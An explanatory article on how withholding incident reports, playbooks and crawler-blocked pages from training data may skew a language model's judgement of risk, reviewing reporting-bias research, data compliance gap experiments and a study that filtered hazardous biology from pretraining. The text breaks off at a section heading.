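# What language models fail to learn when security-sensitive professional writing is withheld from training

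## How safety writing reaches a model, and the ways it is withheld

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it, using a collection of trillions of words, much of it from the public web. Hospitals, airlines, laboratories and corporate security teams write a great deal about risk that never appears there, including incident reports, internal safety procedures, and playbooks, which set out the steps for responding to a given kind of incident. *Withheld writing* is professional text of this sort that a model does not train on because nobody wrote it down, its owner kept it private, or it was public but closed to AI crawlers or filtered out.

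A model trained on a thousand news stories about disasters, and on few of the routine documents in which people prevented one, may develop a *skewed prior*. In statistics, a prior is what one expects before looking at the case at hand. A model with a skewed prior tends to treat some events or actions as more usual, or more sensible, than they are in competent practice, because of what its training text over- or under-represents. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training one model with those routine documents and another without them, then comparing how the two judge risk. The evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of how a document gets into a model.

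### From document to model

Suppose a company fends off an intrusion and posts a report about it on its website. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, may pick it up. The copy may go straight to an AI developer or into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training collections. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists both routes, through Common Crawl and through OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot.

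OpenAI then removes duplicates, screens pages for quality and safety, and tries to reduce the personal information in what is left. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature" and stresses that the model holds general patterns and has no access to the original documents once training ends. A single report is a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI says the text in its collection amounts to more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range.

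Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts, using people's ratings of its replies, carefully prepared examples and written principles. Part of this is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At various stages, developers also add material that no crawler could have found. OpenAI generates synthetic text for fields where specialised data is scarce, and it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. Anthropic obtains non-public datasets from businesses. Both companies train on some users' chats, subject to settings or consent, so an employee who pastes an unpublished internal procedure into a personal account might add it to the training data.

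A document can also reach a model after training through retrieval, when someone gives the model the text during use. Anthropic runs separate crawlers for the two purposes: ClaudeBot collects pages for training, and Claude-User fetches pages to answer users' questions. A site owner can block one and allow the other. The intrusion report could therefore be missing from the training data and still be available through retrieval.

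### Where the writing drops out

The earliest loss occurs when nobody writes the document. People do not write up what they consider routine, and they sometimes avoid creating a record that could hurt them in court, as happens in some breach investigations. Nobody can license or buy an account that was never written, so someone would have to ask the people who were there.

A second body of writing, which includes most playbooks, exists but is restricted by a login, a confidentiality contract or legal privilege, the rule that shields certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers do not get past passwords or paywalls.

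Other pages are open to any reader but closed to AI crawlers, usually through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for the file, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization." OpenAI and Anthropic say they honour these rules. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a more general "no AI training" signal, though a rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority over it. A block on ClaudeBot covers a site's future material but does not settle what happens to pages the crawler copied earlier.

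A robots.txt file has a limited effect because it governs only pages that anyone with a browser could open. Crawlers can't reach an internal playbook on a company's own network, with or without a blocking rule.

Finally, a developer may collect a document and then discard it. A quality filter could remove a terse incident log full of codes and abbreviations, and a safety filter could remove a detailed account of an attack. Both are guesses, because developers publish too little for outsiders to check. EU law now requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training content, but AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reviewed 80 such summaries and found vagueness and incompleteness. OpenAI's summary mentions "legal and government resources" and "technical repositories" among its main crawled sources, which is too general to show whether a particular accident report was included.

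Private workplace writing is less closed to AI developers than it was. After Spirit Airlines shut down in May 2026, Google agreed to pay $10 million for the airline's internal data, which it intends to use to train AI models. The purchase includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, along with audits and project management documents, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The web lacks everyday work records like these. But Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google had by then promised the flight attendants' union to exclude employees' safety and disciplinary records, medical data and drug test results. Pilots' unions, backed by the airlines' lobby group, also objected to the inclusion of confidential aviation safety information, according to ch-aviation's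 *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*. The objections are reasonable, and they mean that a sale of private writing can still leave out some of the writing most relevant to risk.

Smaller sales are becoming routine too. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news digest of the magazine's reporting, describes a broker that has handled more than 150 deals for the code and workspace data of failed startups. According to the digest, no company has released tests comparing training on such data with the alternatives, so it is unknown whether any of it improves a model's judgement.

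### What a model can lose

The simplest things a model can miss are facts. It may not know that a particular backup product fails silently when the disk fills up if the only people who found out recorded it in an internal ticket. A model can also miss procedures. For example, it might be able to explain what ransomware is but not know whom a response team calls first, or what the team copies before switching a machine off.

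A model can learn accurate facts about security incidents and still misjudge how often alerts become serious. If its training text mostly covers alerts that turned into catastrophes, it may predict that the next alert will become one. Even with accurate frequencies, it can learn the wrong way to respond. It might treat shutting down the whole network as the normal response to a suspicious login, or it might continue alone when a competent engineer would stop and ask a colleague, because few published accounts dwell on that step.

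Gaps in a model's knowledge of facts and procedures tend to be noticeable, because its answers are vague or contain made-up details that a specialist can spot. Skewed priors about how often things happen or how to act are harder to notice, because an answer based on them can be fluent and detailed, with each individual fact correct.

### The selection formula

How far withholding distorts frequencies is a matter of arithmetic. Let *q(x)* be the true share of events of type *x*, and let *r(x)* be the chance that an event of that type becomes training text. Then the share of type *x* in the text is

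share of *x* in the text = *q(x)·r(x)* / Σ *q(y)·r(y)*

where the sum runs over all the types *y*, including *x* itself.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An industry has 1,000 security incidents in a year. Its teams contain 90% of them, and the other 10% become breaches. Of the contained incidents, 1% lead to a published account, because there is little to tell. For breaches the rate is 30%, because customers, regulators and reporters want to know what happened.

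| Type of incident (invented figures) | Incidents | Chance of publication | Published accounts | Share of published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 900 | 1% | 9 | 23% |
| Breach | 100 | 30% | 30 | 77% |

If a tenth of events are breaches, and 30% of breaches but only 1% of other events are written up publicly, then breaches make up about 77% of published accounts. Every account may be true, but together they overstate how common breaches are, entirely because breaches are published at a higher rate.

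If the industry publishes 1% of both types, we can expect nine accounts of contained incidents and one of a breach, so breaches make up 10% of the text, the same share as among actual incidents. Withholding at an equal rate loses detail, because 990 of the 1,000 incidents go unpublished, but it introduces no bias. However, chance can easily distort so small a sample. If each of the 100 breaches has a 1% chance of being published, the probability that no breach account appears is about 37%.

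The bias depends only on the ratio between the publication rates. In the example, the true odds of a breach are 100 to 900. Publication multiplies them by 30, the ratio of 30% to 1%, which gives 30 to 9. A collection ten times as large, gathered in the same way, would have the same odds, so collecting more would not remove the bias.

The chance *r(x)* is the product of the chances that someone writes the account, that the owner publishes it, that a crawler may copy it, and that it survives filtering. A stage that keeps the same share of every type does not change the mix. If crawler blocks removed half of the breach accounts and half of the others, the figure of 77% would stay the same. Blocking biases the text only if the sites that block carry a different mix from the sites that don't, and filtering biases it only if the text removed has a different mix from the text kept.

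A single breach can lead to hundreds of articles. The formula still holds in that case, but *r(x)* becomes the average number of texts per event and may exceed one. The formula also holds for actions. If we replace the two types of incident with "the team paused and called a colleague" and "the team improvised", it gives the share of each kind of conduct in the published record.

### Reporting bias

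Researchers in language processing have studied this effect for years as reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. For their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time", which is perhaps the closest phrase in their data to an incident that a team quietly contained.

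They also compare the number of real crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions in the text, so *r(x)* can be calculated for an actual case. Cars had 4,341,688 crashes and 1,748,832 mentions, or about 0.4 mentions per crash. Motorcycles had about 2.7 mentions per crash. Aeroplanes had 83 crashes and 603,933 mentions, or more than 7,000 per crash. Of the total for all three, aeroplanes account for roughly 0.002% of the crashes and 23% of the mentions. The comparison is rough because the crashes are from one country and one year, while the text can refer to any crash anywhere, including fictional ones, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

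Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to people's habits of leaving out what their listeners can take for granted and talking about what interests others. They add that the bias varies with genre. Professional records such as shift logs and alert queues include routine events because recording them is somebody's job. These documents are among the few kinds of text that should reflect roughly how often events actually happen, and organisations seldom publish them.

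Whether a model reproduces the proportions of its training text is a separate empirical question, and the findings are mixed. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that models judged frequent but unspoken events better than a raw count of their training text would allow, but overestimated very rare ones, which amplified the existing bias. Colour became a common test, because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected the true answers from people, because an earlier comparison had taken them from Wikipedia and so carried the same bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on such questions. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models amplify the bias, but the very large ones seemed able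 to overcome it, at least where the bias lies in which words appear next to each other.

More recent work is less encouraging. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. The models tended to be right when the correct answer agreed with frequency patterns and made mistakes more often when it did not. Fine-tuning on such tasks made them more sensitive to frequency.

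Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined models that learn from images with captions. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than that 37 people are standing behind a field. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, express a spatial relation in a way that could teach it. On tests of counting, negation, and spatial and temporal relations, open-source models averaged 54 points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not produce the missing skills, but captions from annotators specifically told to include such information did help.

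None of these studies covered incidents or professional conduct, so applying their findings to withheld writing relies on analogy. The comparison with colour may be too optimistic, because text indirectly mentions that bananas are yellow in many places (recipes, paint names, jokes), and a large model can piece the fact together. Text rarely mentions, even indirectly, how a particular team contained an intrusion. In that respect it resembles the skills that Kamath and colleagues tested, which people almost always leave out of captions and which models did not acquire with scale.

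### What could correct the bias

Post-training can in principle make a model's expectations more accurate. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) proposes a similar approach as a possible remedy for reporting bias: asking people directly for the knowledge they leave unsaid and adding it to the model. OpenAI's work with experienced professionals might serve the same purpose, though the company does not say whether any of them handled incidents.

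Some evidence suggests that post-training changes a model's sense of what is likely. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in forecasts, found that models from the same company lean in opposite directions. On health questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 6.5 on the optimistic side and its Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.2 on the pessimistic side. The paper attributes the difference to post-training, partly because the difference does not follow model size. This is an inference from finished models, which may also differ in other ways. If it is correct, post-training can create a skewed prior as well as repair one.

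Retrieval works best when the model is missing specific information, such as a procedure. A model given the playbook has the procedure, including the telephone numbers. Retrieval helps less with frequencies, because one document describes one case. For the model to estimate how rarely an alert signals a real incident, it would need the organisation's whole incident log or a summary of it. Somebody must also know that a document exists and matters before anyone can supply it.

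The last possibility is that a model infers what the text leaves out. Some procedures follow from general knowledge. A model that has learned that a computer's working memory is lost when the power goes off can infer that investigators should copy it first. Ordinary sentences also hint at what normally happens. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do break. Similarly, a complaint in a report that nobody escalated an alert implies that people usually do. A model could even reverse the selection formula. In the invented example, dividing the 77% by 30 and the 23% by 1, then rescaling, gives the true figure of 10%. But the 30 represents how much likelier a breach is to be published than a contained incident, and working that out requires a count of contained incidents, which is in the logs that organisations keep private.

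## Websites that block AI crawlers, and what a model loses without them

Crawler blocks are easier to study than any other way of withholding writing from training, because the robots.txt files and the pages they cover are both public. Anyone can count the sites that block AI crawlers, and researchers can train one model with the blocked pages and another without them. So far they have found almost no loss on general tests and a small loss in medicine. How far these results apply to writing about risk depends on which sites block crawlers and whether other sites carry the same information.

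### Who blocks

Few sites had rules against AI crawlers before the summer of 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would obey robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked the change using monthly archived copies of robots.txt files from 14,000 websites. The sites were drawn from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training collections made from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites that fully barred at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the roughly 4,000 sites that supply the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

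Site owners usually block AI crawlers by name, and they block some companies more often than others. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. The text a model misses therefore depends partly on which company trains it. Longpre and colleagues also read the sites' terms of service, which restrict crawling for 45% of C4. Most crawlers ignore terms written in ordinary prose, so robots.txt is a better guide to what is missing from training data than to what owners want to withhold.

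Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, extended the count to the million most visited websites. In September 2025, 10.6% of them blocked GPTBot completely. The share was higher among popular sites, at 25.2% of the top thousand. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops.

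The widest difference was among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 3,668 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found a similar gap in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, using a different selection from the same ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Because both studies rely on the same organisation's ratings, the second only partly checks the first.

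Under the selection formula in the previous section, blocking biases a collection when it is unequal. By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures, a crawler that obeys robots.txt can still read 44.6% of the highly rated outlets and 96.3% of the poorly rated ones. This cuts the odds of it reading a highly rated outlet rather than a poorly rated one by more than half. The calculation counts outlets, not words, and assumes that the crawler obeys robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did so. However, *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, reported in 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that refused its crawler.

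### Blocking in 2026

Most of the later counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. HasData and Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), are both web-scraping businesses. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who wrote *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, run a company that measures how visible websites are in AI answers, although they fixed their method before collecting the data. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports a count of leading news sites for the trade publication Press Gazette. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* gives a figure from the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly records how websites are built.

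| Source | Date | Sites | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobitt | January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | Block at least one AI training crawler | 79% |
| HasData | 2026 | News publishers | Block GPTBot | 50.5% |
| HasData | 2026 | Top 10,000 sites | Block GPTBot | 7.9% |
| Zyte | 2026 | Top sites | Block AI crawlers by name | 12.7% |
| specification.website | September 2026 | 668,523 sites | Have rules for AI crawlers | 13.1% |
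| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | Block at least one AI training crawler | 3.2% |

A website's rule for an AI crawler can either block it or let it in. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. TechnologyChecker, citing Cloudflare data for 28 September 2026, reports 1.60 rules that block GPTBot for every rule that allows it.

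Zyte adds that a further 27.2% of sites block all bots, which would bring the total to about four in ten. That is hard to reconcile with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that only 4.0% of the top million sites block even Google's search crawler. Zyte may be counting rules that close only part of a site, or sites that block bots in general but make exceptions for search engines. Without that figure, the share of popular sites blocking GPTBot seems to have stayed at around one in ten since 2025, and the share of news publishers blocking it is one in two or higher, though the samples differ too much to establish a trend.

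Counts of robots.txt files also miss blocking by network providers. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, according to Chowdhury, and can refuse a crawler outright. It reported that the share of its protected sites reached by GPTBot fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year, as more customers blocked it. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search, agent and training crawlers, and said that from 15 September 2026 sites joining Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers on pages with advertisements. According to BlazeCommerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, Cloudflare changed the plan that day and added a separate "Disallow AI Training" setting instead. The default announced in July would mostly have affected commercial publishers, since a regulator's accident reports rarely appear beside advertisements.

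Some sites that block AI crawlers admit them for payment. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Le Monde* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked those of other companies. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has run a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. A year later, Chowdhury writes, the company began changing this to a payment each time a publisher's content appears in an answer. Paying per answer favours pages on topics that many people ask about, so the report of a public inquiry into a chemical spill may earn almost nothing even if it is valuable for training.

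### Sites that write about risk

None of these counts covers standards bodies, security agencies, professional journals or safety regulators as a group, and no such count appears to exist. The closest category is the education group in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data (9.0%), but it combines universities with science sites and services that help pupils cheat.

Some professional publishers block AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) lists the 50 blocked sites with the most documents in a large training collection. They include the medical research publishers JAMA Network and BioMed Central, the scientific publisher Elsevier, and Stack Exchange, where programmers and system administrators help each other with faults.

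Startups seldom block AI training crawlers. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of startups that sell to other businesses, work in finance or make developer tools. On 7 October 2026, only 18 of 569 blocked an AI training crawler, including 5 of the 103 in finance. These companies want people to find their marketing and documentation, and they keep private material behind a login. The count covers each company's main site and six common paths on it, so it could miss a block on a separate documentation site.

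Even a complete count of professional sites would be easy to misread. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, government sites supply about 1% of the tokens and academic sites about 3%. If every government site blocked crawlers, the total amount of text would barely change, and average scores on general tests probably wouldn't change much either. But the collections could lose many of their accident investigations and official safety warnings.

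### The quality of what is left

By one measure, the quality of text in FineWeb, a cleaned English collection made from Common Crawl, has been higher since 2022. It ought to have fallen if careful publishers block AI crawlers and careless ones don't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti drew 10,000 passages from every release since 2015 and scored each from 0 to 5 with the language model that FineWeb's makers use to pick out educational text. The share of text scoring 3 or more averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since.

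This is only partly reassuring. The comparison splits the data in 2022, well before large numbers of sites began to block AI crawlers, so the later average includes years from both before and after the restrictions. The score also measures how educational a passage is, so it could stay high if a collection kept its good biology lessons but lost the few pages on how a laboratory handled a leak.

The same study's figures on partisan text in FineWeb need more care. In one comparison, the share from hyperpartisan right-wing sources grew from 19.3% in 2020 to 24.8% in 2025, and the share from hyperpartisan left-wing sources grew from 18.9% to 22.4%. The denominator is presumably some smaller group of rated sites, which the paper doesn't specify, since nearly half of an English web collection could hardly be hyperpartisan. Another comparison, on a different rating scale, puts all hyperpartisan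 sites together at 27.7%, rising to 31.0%. The paper's discussion gives relative increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right between the periods before and after 2023, far larger than the changes in either comparison.

All these figures suggest an increase, but they do not establish its size. They also do not establish its cause, because two of the comparisons begin in 2020, three years before blocking increased. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly avoid a causal claim.

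### Training with and without the blocked sites

Comparing models shows what is lost more directly than comparing data collections does. Fan and colleagues define the *data compliance gap* as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and an otherwise identical model trained without the sites that have opted out.

They began with FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational value, and removed every document that its site's robots.txt file, as of January 2025, closed to all crawlers or to any of eleven named AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. The overall mix of topics and formats barely changed, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology pages fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Because the cut followed site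 owners' wishes, it reduced coverage of many subjects without eliminating any, whereas deliberate filtering can remove nearly everything on one subject.

Fan and colleagues then trained two models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and each on 100 billion tokens. The first model's training data included blocked pages, and the second's had other pages in their place. The comparison therefore shows whether the blocked pages were better than their replacements, but not what happens when a developer runs short of text.

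On ten general benchmarks, the model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5% and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine benchmarks, the model trained with the blocked sites was ahead by an average of 0.3 points, but neither average difference means much.

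A more serious problem is that models of this size were close to guessing on several of the tests, and a test that is too hard for both models cannot show what either one lacks. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing gets 20%, and the two models got 20.8% and 20.2%. On MMLU, a four-choice exam with questions on law and medicine, guessing gets 25%, and both models got 32.0%.

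No benchmark in the study measures how well a model judges risk. The closest are Social IQa, which covers how people act and react in everyday situations, and PIQA, which covers practical physical tasks. The models differed by 1.1 points on Social IQa and by half a point in the opposite direction on PIQA. Neither test would show whether a model expects most security alerts to end in a breach.

Both models also lacked a lot of other text. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at the time of each visit, so both models are missing pages that were already closed to its crawler. They are also missing everything behind a login and probably terse logs, which would score poorly for educational value. The gap therefore reflects only the loss of pages that sites first left open and later closed.

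That group has probably grown since January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text from before 2024 came from pages that were blocking Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, which may block crawlers more often than other sites, so their estimate does not contradict the 8%. It still suggests that repeating the experiment today would remove more text.

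The two models did differ on Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual questions in several categories. The model trained without the blocked sites was noticeably worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and at spotting claims that people had altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical sites supply much of the web's structured text, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but they did not test either explanation. The first explanation would matter for professional writing because checklists and incident logs are also structured text. However, the benchmark takes its tables from Wikipedia, and remembering a table entry is a different skill from following a checklist.

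### Why losing the news costs so little

Fan and colleagues next simulated all news publishers opting out. From the collection that already lacked the blocked sites, they deleted the articles of 1,158 publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. A third model trained on what was left averaged 42.6%, almost the same as the other two. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

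Part of the explanation is that other sites copy news articles. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of the collection for passages of at least 50 consecutive units of text that also appeared in *The New York Times*. They found such passages in 0.354% of documents in the full version, and in 0.267% after the blocked sites, including the newspaper's own, were removed. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the figure fell from 0.702% to 0.637%.

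Some of the surviving copies were taken from blocked sites. A personal website had reposted a *Times* article about a quantum computing laboratory, and an entertainment site had quoted part of an opinion piece on conservation. In other cases the blocked site had itself republished the text. A Stanford University announcement of a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome appeared on Medical Xpress, which blocks crawlers, and on an Australian health education site, which does not. An Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan also appeared on both kinds of site. Even where no one copies the wording, reference works and smaller outlets often repeat the facts.

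Models do lose some detail without the blocked sites. Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about particular *New York Times* articles. The small model trained with the blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without them 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-R1 got 91.7% without seeing the articles and 99.0% with them. It may have trained on the articles or copies of them, or it may have worked out the answers from its own phrasing of the options. Either way, questions that are hard for a small model can be easy for a large one, so the 1.4-point gap between the small models is weak evidence of what the gap between large ones would be.

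Some arithmetic shows how strongly copies protect a fact. Suppose *n* websites describe an event, and each blocks crawlers with probability *b*, independently of the others. Then

chance that at least one account stays open = 1 − *bⁿ*

Suppose each outlet has a 55% chance of blocking AI crawlers, roughly the rate for highly rated news outlets. If ten outlets cover an event, the chance that a crawler can read at least one account is 99.7%. With three outlets it is 83%, and with one it is 45%. Outlets don't decide independently, since many share an owner, so the true chances for widely reported events are somewhat lower.

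Even when every site blocks at the same rate, which leaves the mix of texts unchanged, events with a single account disappear from the collection far more often than events with many. A breach that every newspaper reported will almost certainly still be covered, but if the only account of a contained intrusion is one engineer's article, blocking at this rate would remove it more often than not.

An organisation holds the only copies of its internal procedures. No news agency distributes them, and employees who posted one might lose their jobs. Public advice on the same subject may exist, and a model can learn from it what a response plan usually contains, but not which step a team rewrote after its plan failed or how many times a year anyone needed the plan. The result for news is therefore weak evidence about private procedures, because the loss of news was softened by copies available elsewhere.

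### The effect of restoring medical text

Fan and colleagues also tested adding blocked text back. They trained a model on permitted sites only, then restored blocked text from a single field near the end of training. The short run used 90 billion tokens before the change and 10 billion after it, and the long run used 1.6 trillion before and 100 billion after. In this final stage, the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, and developers often save their best text for it. The design resembles what might happen if a company licensed a publisher's archive late in training.

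The medical text came from nine large sites. Most, such as WebMD and Healthline, are written for the general public, while JAMA Network and BioMed Central publish research. The two tests relevant to medicine are PubMedQA, whose questions come from biomedical research papers, and the part of Pinocchio that covers claims about public health and science.

| Blocked text restored at the end | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science facts, short run | Health and science facts, long run |
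|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the long training run, restoring the medical sites added 1.6 points on PubMedQA and 2.4 on the fact test. These gains are larger than the changes from restoring non-medical text in the same run, which give an idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Those changes were 0.2 points in either direction on PubMedQA and at most 1.1 on the fact test, some of which could be a real benefit from the science pages. The short training run showed no clear gain, with PubMedQA slightly down and the fact test up by 0.6.

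The 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to eight questions if the paper used the benchmark's usual 500-question test set, which would fit its scores, all multiples of 0.2. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of longer training. One chart caption describes the compliance gap as less prominent in the long run, but the table of medical results shows a larger gap after longer training.

The short run may have shown so little because it restored so little text. The nine medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the collection for this stage, and the restored text kept its natural share. Medical text put back into training was therefore roughly 0.2% of what the model read in the final stretch, or about 20 million tokens in the short run and 200 million in the long run. If such a small addition produced the gains, specialist text is unusually valuable per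 word.

The restored news sites hold only about 1 billion tokens, a tenth of the medical total, which may partly explain why restoring them produced no gain. Copying could also contribute, since many outlets repeat a political story but fewer restate the details of a clinical study. Fan and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

This is the study's most relevant result for withheld professional writing. It suggests that a model can lack specialist knowledge even when its general scores look normal, and that a developer can recover some of that knowledge by adding the right text late in training. But PubMedQA and the fact test only test factual knowledge. They don't cover the other things a doctor draws on when deciding to stop a procedure and ask for a second opinion.

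### A larger model without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more readily than smaller ones, but they leave open whether the gap between models trained with and without the blocked pages changes with size. It could widen because larger models would have learned more from the missing pages, or narrow because they may be better at piecing facts together from the pages that remain.

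The closest thing to a test at larger scale is Apertus, a pair of openly documented models from a Swiss project whose team includes Fan and colleagues. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team ranked websites by how much text each contributed, then checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million in English and the top million in other languages. If a site refused AI crawlers at that date, they deleted the blocked pages from all their web data, back to 2013. They kept the pages of sites whose files were unavailable. The deletions removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

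The larger Apertus averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3% and a little below Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 69.8%. It was well behind on factual knowledge, with 58.9% against Llama's 66.7% and Qwen's 72.5%.

The comparison cannot show that leaving out the blocked sites caused that shortfall, because nobody trained a second Apertus with the sites included. Apertus also differs from the other two models in many other ways. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, the team filtered out toxic content, and its training method discourages word-for-word recall. Hernández-Cano and colleagues add that they did not have time to work out how best to set the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment in training) for models of different sizes.

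The smaller Apertus was also trained without the blocked sites, yet it averaged 56.9% on the same factual tests, compared with 53.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is another reason to doubt that missing sites are the main cause of the larger model's weakness, although the loss may appear only in models large enough to have absorbed the missing detail.

Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs, even retroactively, and still train a capable 70-billion-parameter model. After post-training, the team tested the model's knowledge, instruction following, common sense, coding, mathematics, reasoning and familiarity with different cultures. They also checked for harmful answers, such as those that enable discrimination or respond badly to a person at risk of self-harm. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can decide which of a hundred alerts deserves attention, or when to stop work and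 call someone.

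## An experiment that removed hazardous biology from the training data

Crawler blocks rarely remove a whole subject, so researchers who want to study a model without one have to delete nearly all the text on it and train from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with an area of biology relevant to biological weapons, to test whether removing the subject would make a model safer once anyone could download and alter it. Their experiment is also the clearest controlled test of a missing subject, because the models have the same design and length of training but differ in the text they trained on.

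### How the filter worked

The models have 6.9 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the small models in the study of the data compliance gap. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, of which the first 500 billion were general web text and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material.

The filter's first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant research papers. About 92% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. A small classifier then estimates whether each flagged document is about the hazardous subject.

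O'Brien and colleagues tried several combinations of the word list and the classifier. Their strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the word list flags, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. Their weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

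The word list caught 98% of the labelled test documents about the subject, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The proportion of false alarms was probably much higher in ordinary web text. When the researchers applied the classifier throughout training, with a less cautious threshold, it removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage, or about one in nine of those the word list flagged. Much of what the strong filter removed was therefore probably harmless biology and medicine.

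### Measuring the missing knowledge

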